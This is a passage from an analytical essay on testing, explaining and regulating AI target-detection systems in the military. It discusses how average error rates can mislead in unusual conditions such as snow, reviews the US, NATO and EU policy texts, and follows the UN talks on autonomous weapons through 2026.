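|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 9,900 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Snow | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

A government that required an error rate of no more than 1 per cent would accept this detector, even though a unit using it in the snow would get a wrong label half the time.

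The obvious solution, a separate limit for each condition, requires many more tests. For testers to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate in snow is below 1 per cent, the system must process about 300 snowy images without a mistake. If they distinguish five kinds of weather, four times of day, six kinds of terrain and ten types of vehicle, the 1,200 combinations would require 360,000 images. Even these tests would not cover conditions that arise later, such as a new kind of camouflage net on enemy trucks.

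Even an error rate measured under the right conditions describes a group of cases, while the commander has to decide about one. Suppose the test included 5,000 trucks and the detector mislabelled 25 of them, an error rate of 0.5 per cent. If none of those trucks was a water tanker, the detector might mislabel every tanker and still get the same test result. An analyst looking at a tanker would be wrong to think there was only a 0.5 per cent chance of a mistake.

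Software can reduce this problem by measuring how much a new image differs from the training data and warning the analyst when the difference is large. Such warnings are imperfect, because the software may rate a tanker as very similar to a launcher. Armed forces can also restrict where they use a system. Boothby argues that commanders may assume the systems they receive are lawful, as long as they keep to the limits set in the review and the instructions for use.

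On that view, a commander who ignored instructions not to use the detector in snow would be at fault, while an error in clear weather would raise questions for the people who approved the system. Wood would instead make the handler responsible for what the system does. That seems fair if the handler had seen the detector fail on similar vehicles and used it anyway, but it is harsh if nothing in the handler's training could have revealed the problem.

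### Opening models to governments

Reviewers cannot run all these tests if the manufacturer keeps the model secret. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that companies able to build advanced systems often do not make them explainable, or keep the methods secret to protect a commercial advantage. They propose that companies keep their systems closed to the general market but open them to trusted government partners under strict contracts.

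With full access, government engineers could search the training data for water tankers, test the exact version that soldiers will use, and keep a copy for later inquiries. This would deal with deliberate concealment, but it would not make the weights easier to read. Governments would also need to employ people who can do this work, and Lindelauf and Meerveld stress that armed forces need much more expertise of their own. Courts and the public would still have to rely on what those engineers chose to disclose.

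Lindelauf and Meerveld point out that explanations of object detectors often get worse when the data differ from those used in training. In the snow example, the analyst would then have a poor explanation of a label in the same conditions where the average error rate was most misleading. If so, neither side of the debate has a good answer for unfamiliar cases. The practical options are to find a second source of evidence, wait, or not use the system in those cases.

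### What the main policy texts require

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, including that AI should be "traceable". This principle requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how developers built it. It also calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but does not require anyone to trace an individual output.

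The department's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, repeats this requirement in its 2023 version. As Wood notes, the directive does not specify how staff should gain that understanding. It also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can explain, and for displays that trained operators can readily understand. An engineer could meet the requirement for explainable technology by explaining how a detector works in general, without knowing why it labelled a particular truck a launcher.

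| Text | Closest it comes to requiring an explanation | What this applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle (2020) | Staff understand the technology and can audit its documentation | The system |
| NATO strategy (2021) | AI applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | AI applications, with no separate duty for each output |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Staff can explain the technology, and operators can understand the display | The system and its current status |
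| Political Declaration (2023) | Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation are "transparent and auditable" | Documentation of the system |
| Revised NATO strategy (2024) | The 2021 principles still apply, with no goals for achieving explainability | The same as in 2021 |
| UN expert group's elements (2026) | People can understand the weapon's use and expected effects | The system and its effects |

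NATO came closest to a general commitment in 2021, when it made "Explainability and Traceability" one of its principles. In the Lieber Institute article, Sullivan criticises the later texts for moving away from this principle. The Political Declaration, a non-binding statement that the United States and other countries adopted in 2023, does not mention explainability. Sullivan compares its wording to an account of a model's parts that leaves out the model.

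Sullivan suggests two causes. The success of ChatGPT may have encouraged governments to develop systems first and worry about explanations later, and many people believe that more accurate models are necessarily harder to explain. Recent work on interpretable language models has weakened that belief, although that work has not tested the models on targeting. Someone who agreed with Wood could see the change as sensible, because armed forces know how to provide documentation, testing and training.

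In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that put more emphasis on speed. It set a goal of using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and instructed officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Neither deals with explanations, but the 30-day goal affects both alternatives to them. Testers who already had the 360,000 images could run a new model on all of them in an hour, at a hundredth of a second each. But new abilities would need new tests, and handlers could not get to know a model as Wood recommends if another replaced it a few months later.

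The EU's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of some important decisions that rely on high-risk AI, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that made the decision must answer, but may be able to do so without explaining the network's calculations. The act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. A military version could require officers to record which outputs they relied on and what other evidence they checked. This would be much more achievable than explaining every output.

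### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC's 2021 wording also included the ability to explain those effects.

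Under the draft, states should test weapons in realistic simulations and train operators to understand what the weapons can and cannot do. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Wood recommends similar measures. The draft does not require individual outputs to be explained, although it does require states to have effective ways of investigating possible violations. An investigation would be difficult without stored outputs, which the draft does not mention.

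At informal talks in January 2026, some participants complained that the text had lost previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The group adopted its final elements by consensus on 4 September. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then summarised them at a preparatory meeting, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

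Governments also disagree about what the elements commit them to. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, Turkey's view was that they create no new legal obligations and do not require anyone to share source code or training data. At the later meeting, Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control these weapons. Opening models to trusted government partners would fit both positions, since a state could do that privately with its own suppliers, but outsiders would have no right to check.

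The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but the conference did not commit to binding rules. It decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for the weak result.

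Even a binding treaty based on these elements would not cover many of the outputs that people now have to review. The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It would apply to a drone that chose and attacked a truck by itself, but not to a program that ranked the truck third on a list and gave a person 40 seconds to decide whether to attack it.
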